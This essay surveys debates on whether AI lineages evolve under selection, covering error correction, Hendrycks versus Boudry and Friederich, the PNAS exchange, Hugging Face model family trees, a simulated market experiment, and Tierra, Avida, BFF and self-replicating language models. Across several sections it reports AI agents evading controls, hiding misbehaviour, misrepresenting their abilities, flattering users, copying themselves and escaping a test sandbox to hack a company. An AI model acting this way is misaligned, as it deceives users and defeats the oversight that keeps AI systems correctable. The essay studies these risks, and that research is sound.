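In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply error correction to the goals of institutions. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and that error correction could preserve them accurately. With copies kept in many places to protect those values from local disasters, they argue, an institution could remain stable until a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent action interrupted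 it.

The argument is simplest if the goals sit in a separate file that the system reads but never edits, because preserving them is then no harder than preserving any other file. Today's neural networks have no such file. Any goals they have are spread across the same numbers as everything else they have learned, so further training can change both. Designers could keep an untouched copy of the early system and ask it to approve later decisions, but it might not understand a world that had changed a great deal.

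### What repairing digits leaves out

An exchange in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* shows that the two sides disagree about what error-correcting codes can do. One participant suggests that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough of these codes that almost no copy would be corrupted before the heat death of the universe. Another replies that this attributes a "magical quality" to the codes, as if they worked at every level of a system.

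The reply is right about what the codes do. A perfect copy of a program with a security flaw still has the flaw, and a checksum will confirm that a malicious program arrived intact. Two factories can interact badly even if their software was copied without error. A design can also become harmful when its surroundings change. For example, a type of pump that does no harm when there are a thousand may drain a region's groundwater when there are a million.

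But designers have defences other than error correction. In the discussion of von Neumann's 1948 lecture, a participant named Weiss doubted that anyone could foresee the countless disturbances that a nervous system survives and build in a remedy for each. Von Neumann answered that designers need to foresee only the general types of error. A circuit that works as long as every resistor stays within 10 per cent of its standard value will withstand any disturbance that keeps the resistors in that range. Similarly, an oxygen monitor would register a dangerous fall whatever its cause. This answers part of the objection, but someone must still know which quantities to watch, and nobody has a complete list for a planet's machinery.

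Deliberate change is a harder problem. *Metagoals Endowing* (Goertzel, 2024) considers AI systems that upgrade their own software and hardware in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen. The aim is for such a system to keep its top-level goals or change them only moderately. Error correction cannot distinguish a good upgrade from a bad one, because both differ from the stored version. The system would need to test whether the new version still has the right goals, which is much harder than comparing digits.

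A compromise would be to freeze the goals, the off switch and the copying machinery and let everything else improve. Von Neumann's automaton already works somewhat like this, since changes to A, B or C usually end the lineage while changes to D can persist. But selection can still act on D and any other part that isn't frozen. If one drill mines metal faster than another, machines with that drill will make more copies of themselves.

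Defenders of substrate-needs convergence add that selection would remove error correction, because machines that skip the checks save resources. But the checks would have to miss the mutation that removes them, so mutation alone seems unlikely to produce such machines. A builder who left out the checks to save money is a more plausible source. Selection can also favour accurate copying, as it did in Bourrat's simulations, and some language models lower their own mutation rate.

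### Sameness by design

Exact copying works best for machinery that has digital instructions, does not learn and never redesigns itself. The case for exact copying shows that such machines could copy themselves for a very long time without evolving, if their makers accepted that they could not adapt. It does not refute Landry's argument, which covers only machinery that keeps learning.

Even with exact copying, selection could still act on differences that existed at the start. If two companies each released a design that was copied exactly, and the designs grew at different rates, the faster-growing design would take over. After that, the mix would hardly change, because no new designs would appear.

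The result would last, since repair would undo small disturbances and no new variant would arise to displace the winning design. But somebody would have chosen to build that design. Different designers in separate histories could lock in different machines or goals, and each could last equally well. Error correction would also preserve the designers' mistakes, because it restores whatever the original description contained.

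## Whether competition or human breeding shapes AI lineages

Exact copying could stop AI systems from evolving, but today's developers want their systems to change. They retrain models, adapt other people's models, rewrite the instructions and drop the versions that disappoint them. This creates lineages, each made up of a system and all its descendants, in which later versions inherit much from earlier ones.

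Researchers disagree about what shapes these lineages. Some think competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection, and will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. Others compare AI systems to dogs, whose traits depend on which dogs people allow to breed.

### The case that competition favours selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that competition shapes AI lineages in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that his argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems that differ from each other, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. Hendrycks argues that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between partners who can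 repay each other, and he doubts that either condition would hold between people and AI systems that surpass them at everything.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour, not motives. Suppose two shipping firms use AI agents to book cargo. A manager approves each booking at one firm, while the other firm's agent acts alone and books twice as fast. If customers care about speed, the second firm grows and its rivals adopt the same agent. The unsupervised agent spreads and managers lose some of their control, although neither the agent nor anyone else intended this. Armies face a similar pressure if a commander who waits for human approval loses to one who doesn't.

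In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of this argument. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and could not see how a series of verbal arguments justified so high a figure. Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first is that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. The second is that people can use contracts that reward good work. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that are indifferent to risk. Systems that dislike risk will do less than they should, but often still a fair amount, and people might stop investing in systems that did nothing useful.

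### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They reply that dog breeding meets them too, so the conditions alone cannot predict selfishness. To compare different kinds of evolution, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Instead of asking whether a population evolves by natural selection, yes or no, this approach places it along several dimensions:

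| Dimension | Standard Darwinian case | Further from the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | So poor that gains disappear, or perfect |
| Effect of small changes | Usually a small change in fitness | Often a sudden failure |
| Reason for success | The individual's own features | Luck or location |
| Reproduction | Special cells, such as eggs and sperm, start the next generation | No clear division between reproductive and other parts |
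| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Many sources, including unrelated lineages |
| Direction | Nobody plans the variants or picks the winners | Intelligent agents do both |

Most computer viruses copy themselves at different rates but do not mutate, so they are a marginal case. AI development is also far from the standard case, because developers borrow improvements from rival lineages and make large planned changes instead of many small ones.

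Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension. People can direct evolution by designing variants and by choosing which ones survive, and the choosing matters more. Even if every variant arose at random, breeders who bred only the gentle ones would end up with gentle animals. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed them, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness and meekness spreads.

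Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that AI undergoes selection, and a narrow one, which covers only blind selection, to predict what that selection will produce.

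That is a fair objection to the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. But Hendrycks also relies on competition, which could push AI in a particular direction even if people make every choice. Boudry and Friederich agree that markets can produce results that no participant intended. They compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and conclude that even ruthless competition need not produce dangerous traits. In aviation, at least, buyers can see the worst failures, so an airline that saved money by buying crash-prone planes would soon lose passengers.

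Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, that is, if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. But even feral AI might not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their own development.

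A clever AI system might work out which traits people reject and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so the hiding does not explain how selection would produce selfishness. They acknowledge that such a system could still cause a catastrophe, but not one caused by selection. For selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be a little more deceptive than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against the deception.

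Eric Drexler questions whether AI systems are the kind of thing that would develop a survival instinct. In a passage quoted in Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that must struggle to survive. A single AI product may start dozens of models for brief tasks and then discard them, so it has no lasting body to protect.

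This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to fear being switched off the way animals fear death. But selection among components can still change how whole systems behave. Genes are components, and copies of them outlast the bodies they help build. If companies keep the training procedures whose models win the most customers, traits that win customers will spread, even if each copy of a model runs only briefly.

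### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", their term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding would keep AI under control.

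Their reason is that farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control cows. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the warning that, although thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

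AI systems would not need to surpass human intelligence to cause harm, just as the rabies virus needs no intelligence to manipulate mammals. Müller and colleagues also expect that any AI system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

AI will probably evolve faster than organisms, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. They could also take in ready-made parts. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene that a different lineage has already evolved. A language model might similarly work out what it needs to spread, find code that does it, and add that code to itself. Boudry and Friederich think this kind of borrowing makes AI evolution less Darwinian, but even if it does, that does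 not make AI evolution slower or safer.

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect limit on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistance. They therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

Whether control has to be complete depends on how often a way around it appears. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet, each tries to copy itself twice before it stops running, and one new copy in a million has a change that lets it evade the defences.

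- If defenders block 45 per cent of the attempts, each program leaves 1.1 successors on average. The population grows, and an evasive copy will almost certainly appear in time.
- If they block 60 per cent, each program leaves 0.8 successors. The population dies out after about 4,000 more copies, with a 1 in 250 chance that any of them is evasive.
- If they block 99 per cent, only about 20 more copies appear, and the chance falls to 1 in 49,000.

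Imperfect control can work well against blind mutation but is much riskier against programs that search for ways to evade it. If one new copy in 1,000 finds a way, the chance of an evasive copy is about 98 per cent when defenders block 60 per cent of attempts, and still 2 per cent when they block 99 per cent.

Besides restricting replication, Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of AI models as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception.

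### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 with a shorter version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but disagrees about how close such evolution is.

Müller and colleagues cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, as a sign that AI is moving toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that which agents leave descendants depends largely on their success at two sets of coding tasks chosen by people. That makes the system closer to corn breeding than to life in the wild.

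Boudry also denies that intelligence by itself makes a system harder to control. For decades, people have selected chess programs for playing strength. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster, and they are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only play chess. An AI agent with access to email, money and other computers has far more ways to use its abilities against the people who run it.

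Müller and colleagues argue that nobody is in charge of breeding AI models that anyone can download and modify. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack or to get past filters. Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central programme, and these diverged because the breeders wanted different things. By the same reasoning, having many independent users should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

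When people select models for engagement or for attacks, Boudry attributes the harm to human intentions, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. But the cigarette example also supports the other side, because smokers decide which brands survive, and their choices result in a product that kills many of them.

Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, and that eliminating them all would be very hard. But Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and loyal AI systems could help to hunt down the feral ones. Boudry acknowledges humans as one exception, because they drove several species of large animals to extinction.

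A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral AI would keep some of the traits people had bred into it, as feral dogs do. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, partly supports this. It notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for life in the wild, but that it can sometimes be reversed. Breeding AI to be docile might therefore only delay the danger.

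Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can fail even while people remain in control. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by what they do in tests. Tests easily miss rare catastrophic failures, and breeders cannot select against flaws they never see. For example, a system that fails once in a million uses has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

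The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues agree that this is not yet evolution, but they argue that it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits and for most of history knew nothing about genes. He adds that precaution can also be deadly, because opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuels, and the pollution caused tens of thousands of early deaths. The comparison with breeders is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous dog can hurt a few people before its owner finds out, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model is in every copy.

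Boudry also argues that apparent deception in language models lacks a key feature of deception in nature. When a moth's wing patterns fool predators, the moth survives and its genes spread. According to Boudry, a deployed language model gains no such advantage when it misleads someone. This is plausible for one conversation but less so for a whole lineage, because companies use people's ratings and purchases to decide which models to develop further. If misleading answers get better ratings, the training methods that produce them can spread.

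Another reader cited an incident in which an agent running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that people can lose control of what an AI system does, but it would be evidence of feral evolution only if the agent had also left modified copies that went on to copy themselves.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

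The dispute also depends on what AI systems inherit. The best records of this come from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of AI models. Developers made many of these models by modifying earlier ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from Hugging Face data on 1.86 million models.

In one tree, an IBM model has 146 descendants. Eighteen come directly from the original, but only two of those have descendants of their own. Both are fine-tuned models, which someone trained further on new data. Most of the others are versions compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

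Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' descriptions, which list details such as licence, languages and task. Related models had much more similar descriptions than models picked at random. Unexpectedly, models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Thousands of developers must be making many of the same changes, because random changes would not make models with the same parent more similar to each other than to that parent. Suppose a parent has 20 labels, and four of them change at random in each child. Each child then shares 16 labels with the parent, but two children share only about 13 with each other. If every child instead has the same three changes and one of its own, it still shares 16 labels with the parent but about 18 with another child.

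Several of these changes run mostly in one direction:

- **Licences.** About 15 per cent of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent. The trend is from commercial or restrictive licences toward permissive ones and ones that require derivatives to stay open, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.
- **Languages.** Descendants support fewer languages, and the drift is strongly toward English.
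- **Documentation.** A parent's documentation is about twice as long as its child's. In about 30 per cent of derived models, the documentation includes a phrase indicating that software generated it.

Licences tend to change in a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one, and 84 per cent did. If changes in both directions were equally common, even the best ranking would fit only about half of them.

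This looks like breeding by many people, since people decide which models to adapt and what to change. But the breeders are less independent than Boudry's comparison with dogs suggests. They use the same software, which generates the same kind of documentation for all of them, and many probably want to reach the same English-speaking market. Separate breeders can therefore change their lineages in the same direction without coordinating.

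Licence restrictions are a weak way to control a lineage because everyone who copies a model must choose to pass them on. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the terms. In the licence data, however, developers who adapt a Gemma-licensed model and change the licence most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions.

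However, these trends are not evidence that some models outcompete others. In the Price equation, a difference between parent and child belongs to the second term, which covers everything except selection. To detect selection, researchers would have to test whether, for instance, models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones. Laufer and colleagues offer market pressure and developers' habits only as possible explanations for the trends. They also studied descriptions of models rather than their behaviour, so their results cannot show whether honesty or obedience is inherited.

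### Whether breeders get what they want

People clearly do most of the selecting, but it is disputed whether they select the traits they want or similar-looking traits that sell. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they change a breed without meaning to. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin found that unconscious selection was fundamental to domestication, because natural selection inevitably operates even in human-made surroundings.

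Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in an experiment reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of 20 AI agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising a copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, but it had no information about which changes would increase profits.

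In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (piece of a word) they wrote. Only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens per answer made a profit. The agents did not know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market. The researchers also ran a neutral version in which they removed agents at random. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds.

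| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed, even though the market did not penalize accurate answers. The model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

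The neutral runs help to rule out the possibility that the rewriting model was biased toward short prompts that discouraged working. That bias should have lowered accuracy in the neutral runs too, but accuracy tended to rise, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. Selection in the token market may therefore have had to overcome a tendency for rewriting to raise accuracy.

The result took only about 50 replacements in each population of the token market. Boudry had argued that a desire for dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The experiment does not refute that claim, because giving careless answers is much simpler than seeking dominance. But it shows that an unwanted trait can take over in a few generations when it is closely tied to one the market rewards.

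Pilgrim and colleagues knew about the link between working and accuracy, and chose the task because of it. Real customers would also notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Their results can be used to estimate how much checking would prevent the collapse, which is the kind of calculation Cowen asked for. At the end, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. If customers paid for tokens and also fined agents for errors they found, the accurate agents would do better when

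chance of checking × fine > 283/0.84 ≈ 337

Customers would have to check at least 67 per cent of the answers if the fine were 500, but only about 7 per cent if it were 5,000. Contracts with large fines can therefore keep breeding going in the intended direction even if people check only a small sample, as Cowen hoped.

But this works only if a check can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anyone with a calculator can check a multiplication, but few people can check legal advice or a medical diagnosis. If people judge such answers by how confident they sound, more checking will select for confidence. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and others that optimising AI models for human approval makes them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. They also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions, came to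 misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts as a result. Those agents learned individually rather than being selected from a population, but selection by buyers who made the same mistake would also favour misrepresentation.

Competition does not always select for selfishness. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues also describe, agents played a game where they could give resources to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those using Gemini 1.5. The same survival rule therefore had opposite effects on different models, although biases in how agents wrote new strategies may explain part of the difference.

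Boudry's best evidence for successful domestication is that AI companies retrain models that misbehave, and that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people intend. Commercial pressure helps, since customers do not want an assistant that lies to them. But a model's test scores can improve without its underlying behaviour improving. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, strong penalties for visible misbehaviour taught models to hide it. So when companies select against the deception they detect, they can also favour models that deceive without being caught.

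People who control reproduction therefore get the traits they want only to the extent that they can recognise those traits, and only while AI systems still depend on people to run and copy them. The comparison with dogs works well when buyers can easily check the results, such as whether a calculator's answers are right or a plane crashes. Hendrycks's worry has more force when they can't, even if no AI system ever goes feral. Different buyers may also make the same mistake. Dog breeders had varied tastes, but most users of AI want to pay less for computing, and many developers rely on the same tests. If a shortcut that saves computing passes those tests, separate lineages could all adopt it.

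*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact AI agents keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools and model changes. Regulators would assess whether a system can copy itself, pass on changes, produce variants, undergo selection and act on the outside world. The proposal would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Researchers could use the lineage records to test whether versions that mislead their users leave more successors than versions that don't.

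## What happens when programs copy themselves

On Hugging Face, people make the copies, and in the token market a language model wrote each new agent's prompt. Other researchers have studied programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Because these researchers can save and examine every generation, they can directly test whether machine lineages produce enough heritable variation and whether they keep evolving, both of which arguments about machine evolution often assume.

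### Tierra

Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. A random change breaks almost any program in an ordinary machine language, so Ray designed a language with only 32 different instructions. Its programs jump to other code by searching for a short pattern instead of using an exact memory address.

Ray then wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. The programs took turns on the processor. Once memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Copying introduced an error about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so 3 to 8 per cent of the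 original program's copies had a new mutation. Random changes elsewhere in memory added more mutations.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions that the system executed. One mutation could turn the marker in front of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a child without a copying routine. Programs in Tierra can run but not overwrite each other's code, so the child, which could not copy itself alone, used the copying routine of any full-length program nearby. Such parasites outcompeted their hosts until hosts became rare. Most parasites then failed to find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered.

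Ray did not design any of the relationships that evolved among the programs. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Other programs became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite's processor kept making copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Later, programs evolved that could copy themselves only when they were next to similar ones, and then 27-instruction cheaters exploited this cooperation.

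Parasites also slowed competitive takeover. Ray switched off mutation and started a population with programs of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes were left. When he added one parasite to the same starting mix, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite's.

Many lineages shrank because shorter programs take less time to copy. In Ray (1996), an 82-byte ancestor executed 8.39 instructions per byte copied, or about 688 in total, while a 23-byte descendant needed only about 114. A 26-byte descendant, although longer, needed only about 97 because it copied two bytes on each pass through its loop.

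But the direction of this change depended on a number the experimenter chose. If every program gets the same amount of processor time per turn, small programs have the advantage. If processor time rises faster than program length, large programs have the advantage, and in one such run they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Standish (2006), in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, calls the penalty on more complex programs parsimony pressure. The shrinking populations therefore don't show that self-copying programs inevitably become small.

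Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that size gave no built-in advantage. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them. Long quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones, and during some of the chaotic periods no program produced offspring of even its own length.

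Two populations died out after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, and at that rate a 1,000-instruction program has a 33 to 63 per cent chance of at least one error per copy. Ray suggests that the programs may have "melted", much as a long description does beyond Eigen's error threshold.

### Longer programs without more complexity

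Self-copying programs can grow longer without continuing to innovate. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* analysed a Tierra run of 6 billion instructions in which the longest programs reached 526 instructions. Standish measured complexity by setting the programs against each other in pairs and estimating how much of each program affected its behaviour in those encounters. The 80-instruction ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than 3 billion instructions into the run had a complexity of only about 34, so most of its length made no difference to its behaviour in the encounters.

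Complexity showed no sign of rising during the run, though Standish allows that a much longer one might turn out differently. Standish says that both Tierra and its successor Avida produce a rich variety of programs at first but eventually peter out, probably because they exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. The result of this single run still counts against Ray's early hope that programs would keep generating complexity by adapting to one another.

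### Complex functions in Avida

Avida's users can reward programs for doing calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used such rewards to find out how a complicated ability evolves. They filled a grid of 3,600 places with copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions, 15 of which copied the program while the other 35 did nothing. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. When the original program copied itself, the copy had 0.225 mutations on average.

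A program got extra processor time the first time it performed each of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled its processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 zeros and ones and marks each position where they match. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU.

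After roughly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though they tested more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. The populations therefore needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

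In one population, the researchers traced all 111 steps from the ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU. Forty-five of the steps were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code, but one of them produced the mutation that completed EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful step, EQU disappeared. The function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and it lasted for the rest of the experiment because selection removed programs that lost it.

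These results suggest that a lineage of machines is more likely to evolve a complicated trait, such as a way to evade inspection, if the environment rewards partial versions as well as the finished one. The reward for the finished trait also mattered. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU damaged something else the program did, so it would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing.

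### Replicators from random programs

Ray and Lenski's group both began with a program that could already copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs were written in a language called BFF, in which only ten of the 256 byte values are commands. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves again. Because programs and data shared the same space, running a pair could rewrite both halves. The researchers set no goal or reward, and the number of programs stayed constant.

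In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup of programs, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Lucky starting programs could not explain the result, because only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Background mutation could not explain it either, because about half the runs without mutation still ended in takeover.

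When the researchers placed a single working replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs. It could easily land in the second half of a pair, where the program in front might overwrite it before it had made a copy.

Other replicators sometimes followed the first successful one. In one BFF run, a replicator arose at about epoch 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros, which end loops in that language. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over. In another language, Forth, programs on a grid could interact only with near neighbours. One replicator covered the grid, but its descendants diverged, and several slightly different replicators were still competing 20,000 steps later.

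Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. One version of Forth has a replicator only one byte long, and replicators took over almost every run with it within 1,000 epochs. No replicator appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None arose in a variant with a 25-byte replicator either. Yet when the researchers put a hand-written replicator into either soup, it often took over quickly. An environment can therefore support self-copying programs that it has almost no chance of producing.

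Two years later, a follow-up by some of the same researchers revised the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could recognise a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. They compared the number of programs they had to test before finding the first one:

| Source of new programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Programs in the soup rewriting each other | 5 million |
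| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more helpful byte value counted among the commands | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators. Most of these comparisons replaced whole programs at once, but the last mix still beat the soup when only one byte in 200 changed at each step, needing about 1.9 million programs. With all byte values equally likely, the same slow mutation needed about 950 million, so the mix mattered a great deal. The researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose a better mix, whereas the soup shifted toward a better one by itself.

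Replicators still needed interaction to take over, since programs that mutate separately cannot spread through a population. Knierim and colleagues also stopped programs in the soup from building long pieces of code out of shorter copied ones. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the strictest limits, but they did not take over. Chance can produce the first replicator, but its later success depends on whether the environment lets it copy itself over other programs.

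Early replicators don't have to copy themselves well. Researchers have also found replicators among random programs in Avida. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) describes some that make exact copies unless a random mutation occurs, and others that always copy themselves inaccurately but eventually evolve into accurate replicators. Bourrat's simulations showed the same progression from poor to reliable inheritance.

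### Five ways a language model could reproduce

The programs in these experiments are tiny, and none resembles a modern AI system. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) examines whether a language model could reproduce and evolve, and compares five ways it might do so. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In this paper, its "genome" is a text containing instructions for building and training a new model.

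| Method | What the new model inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file of weights | The exact weights | None | A file copy | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Train a new model from a genome | The genome | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy the weights and mutate them | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
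| Teach a new model from the old one's output | The genome and some knowledge | Errors in writing the genome out | Days on a graphics card | Copies the genome well but loses knowledge |
| Copy the weights and train further on an inherited set of texts | The weights and the texts | Changes to the texts | One round of further training | Untested |

The first method takes the fewest resources, and AI agents have already copied their own weights in other researchers' tests. But a file copy is exact, so it produces no new variants for selection to act on. Copying errors are normally a flaw in software, but a lineage that copies itself without redesign can evolve only if some occur.

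Training a new model from a genome introduces errors without anyone adding them. The genome, like the description in von Neumann's automaton, has two uses. The computer runs it as a program that builds and trains a new model, and the new model trains on the same text until it can write it out. The model writes one character at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it has learned. If it has not memorised the genome perfectly, it sometimes picks the wrong character, and the next model inherits the error.

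Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze sampled 20 offspring from each of three generations. In each generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal, because almost any change to computer code breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but never runs. One child with an altered comment passed the change to all 20 of its own children, so non-fatal mutations could be inherited.

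Models other than Opus could also write such a genome. Five of nine leading models that Hintze asked wrote one whose offspring reproduced in turn, as did two of seven somewhat smaller models with downloadable weights. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

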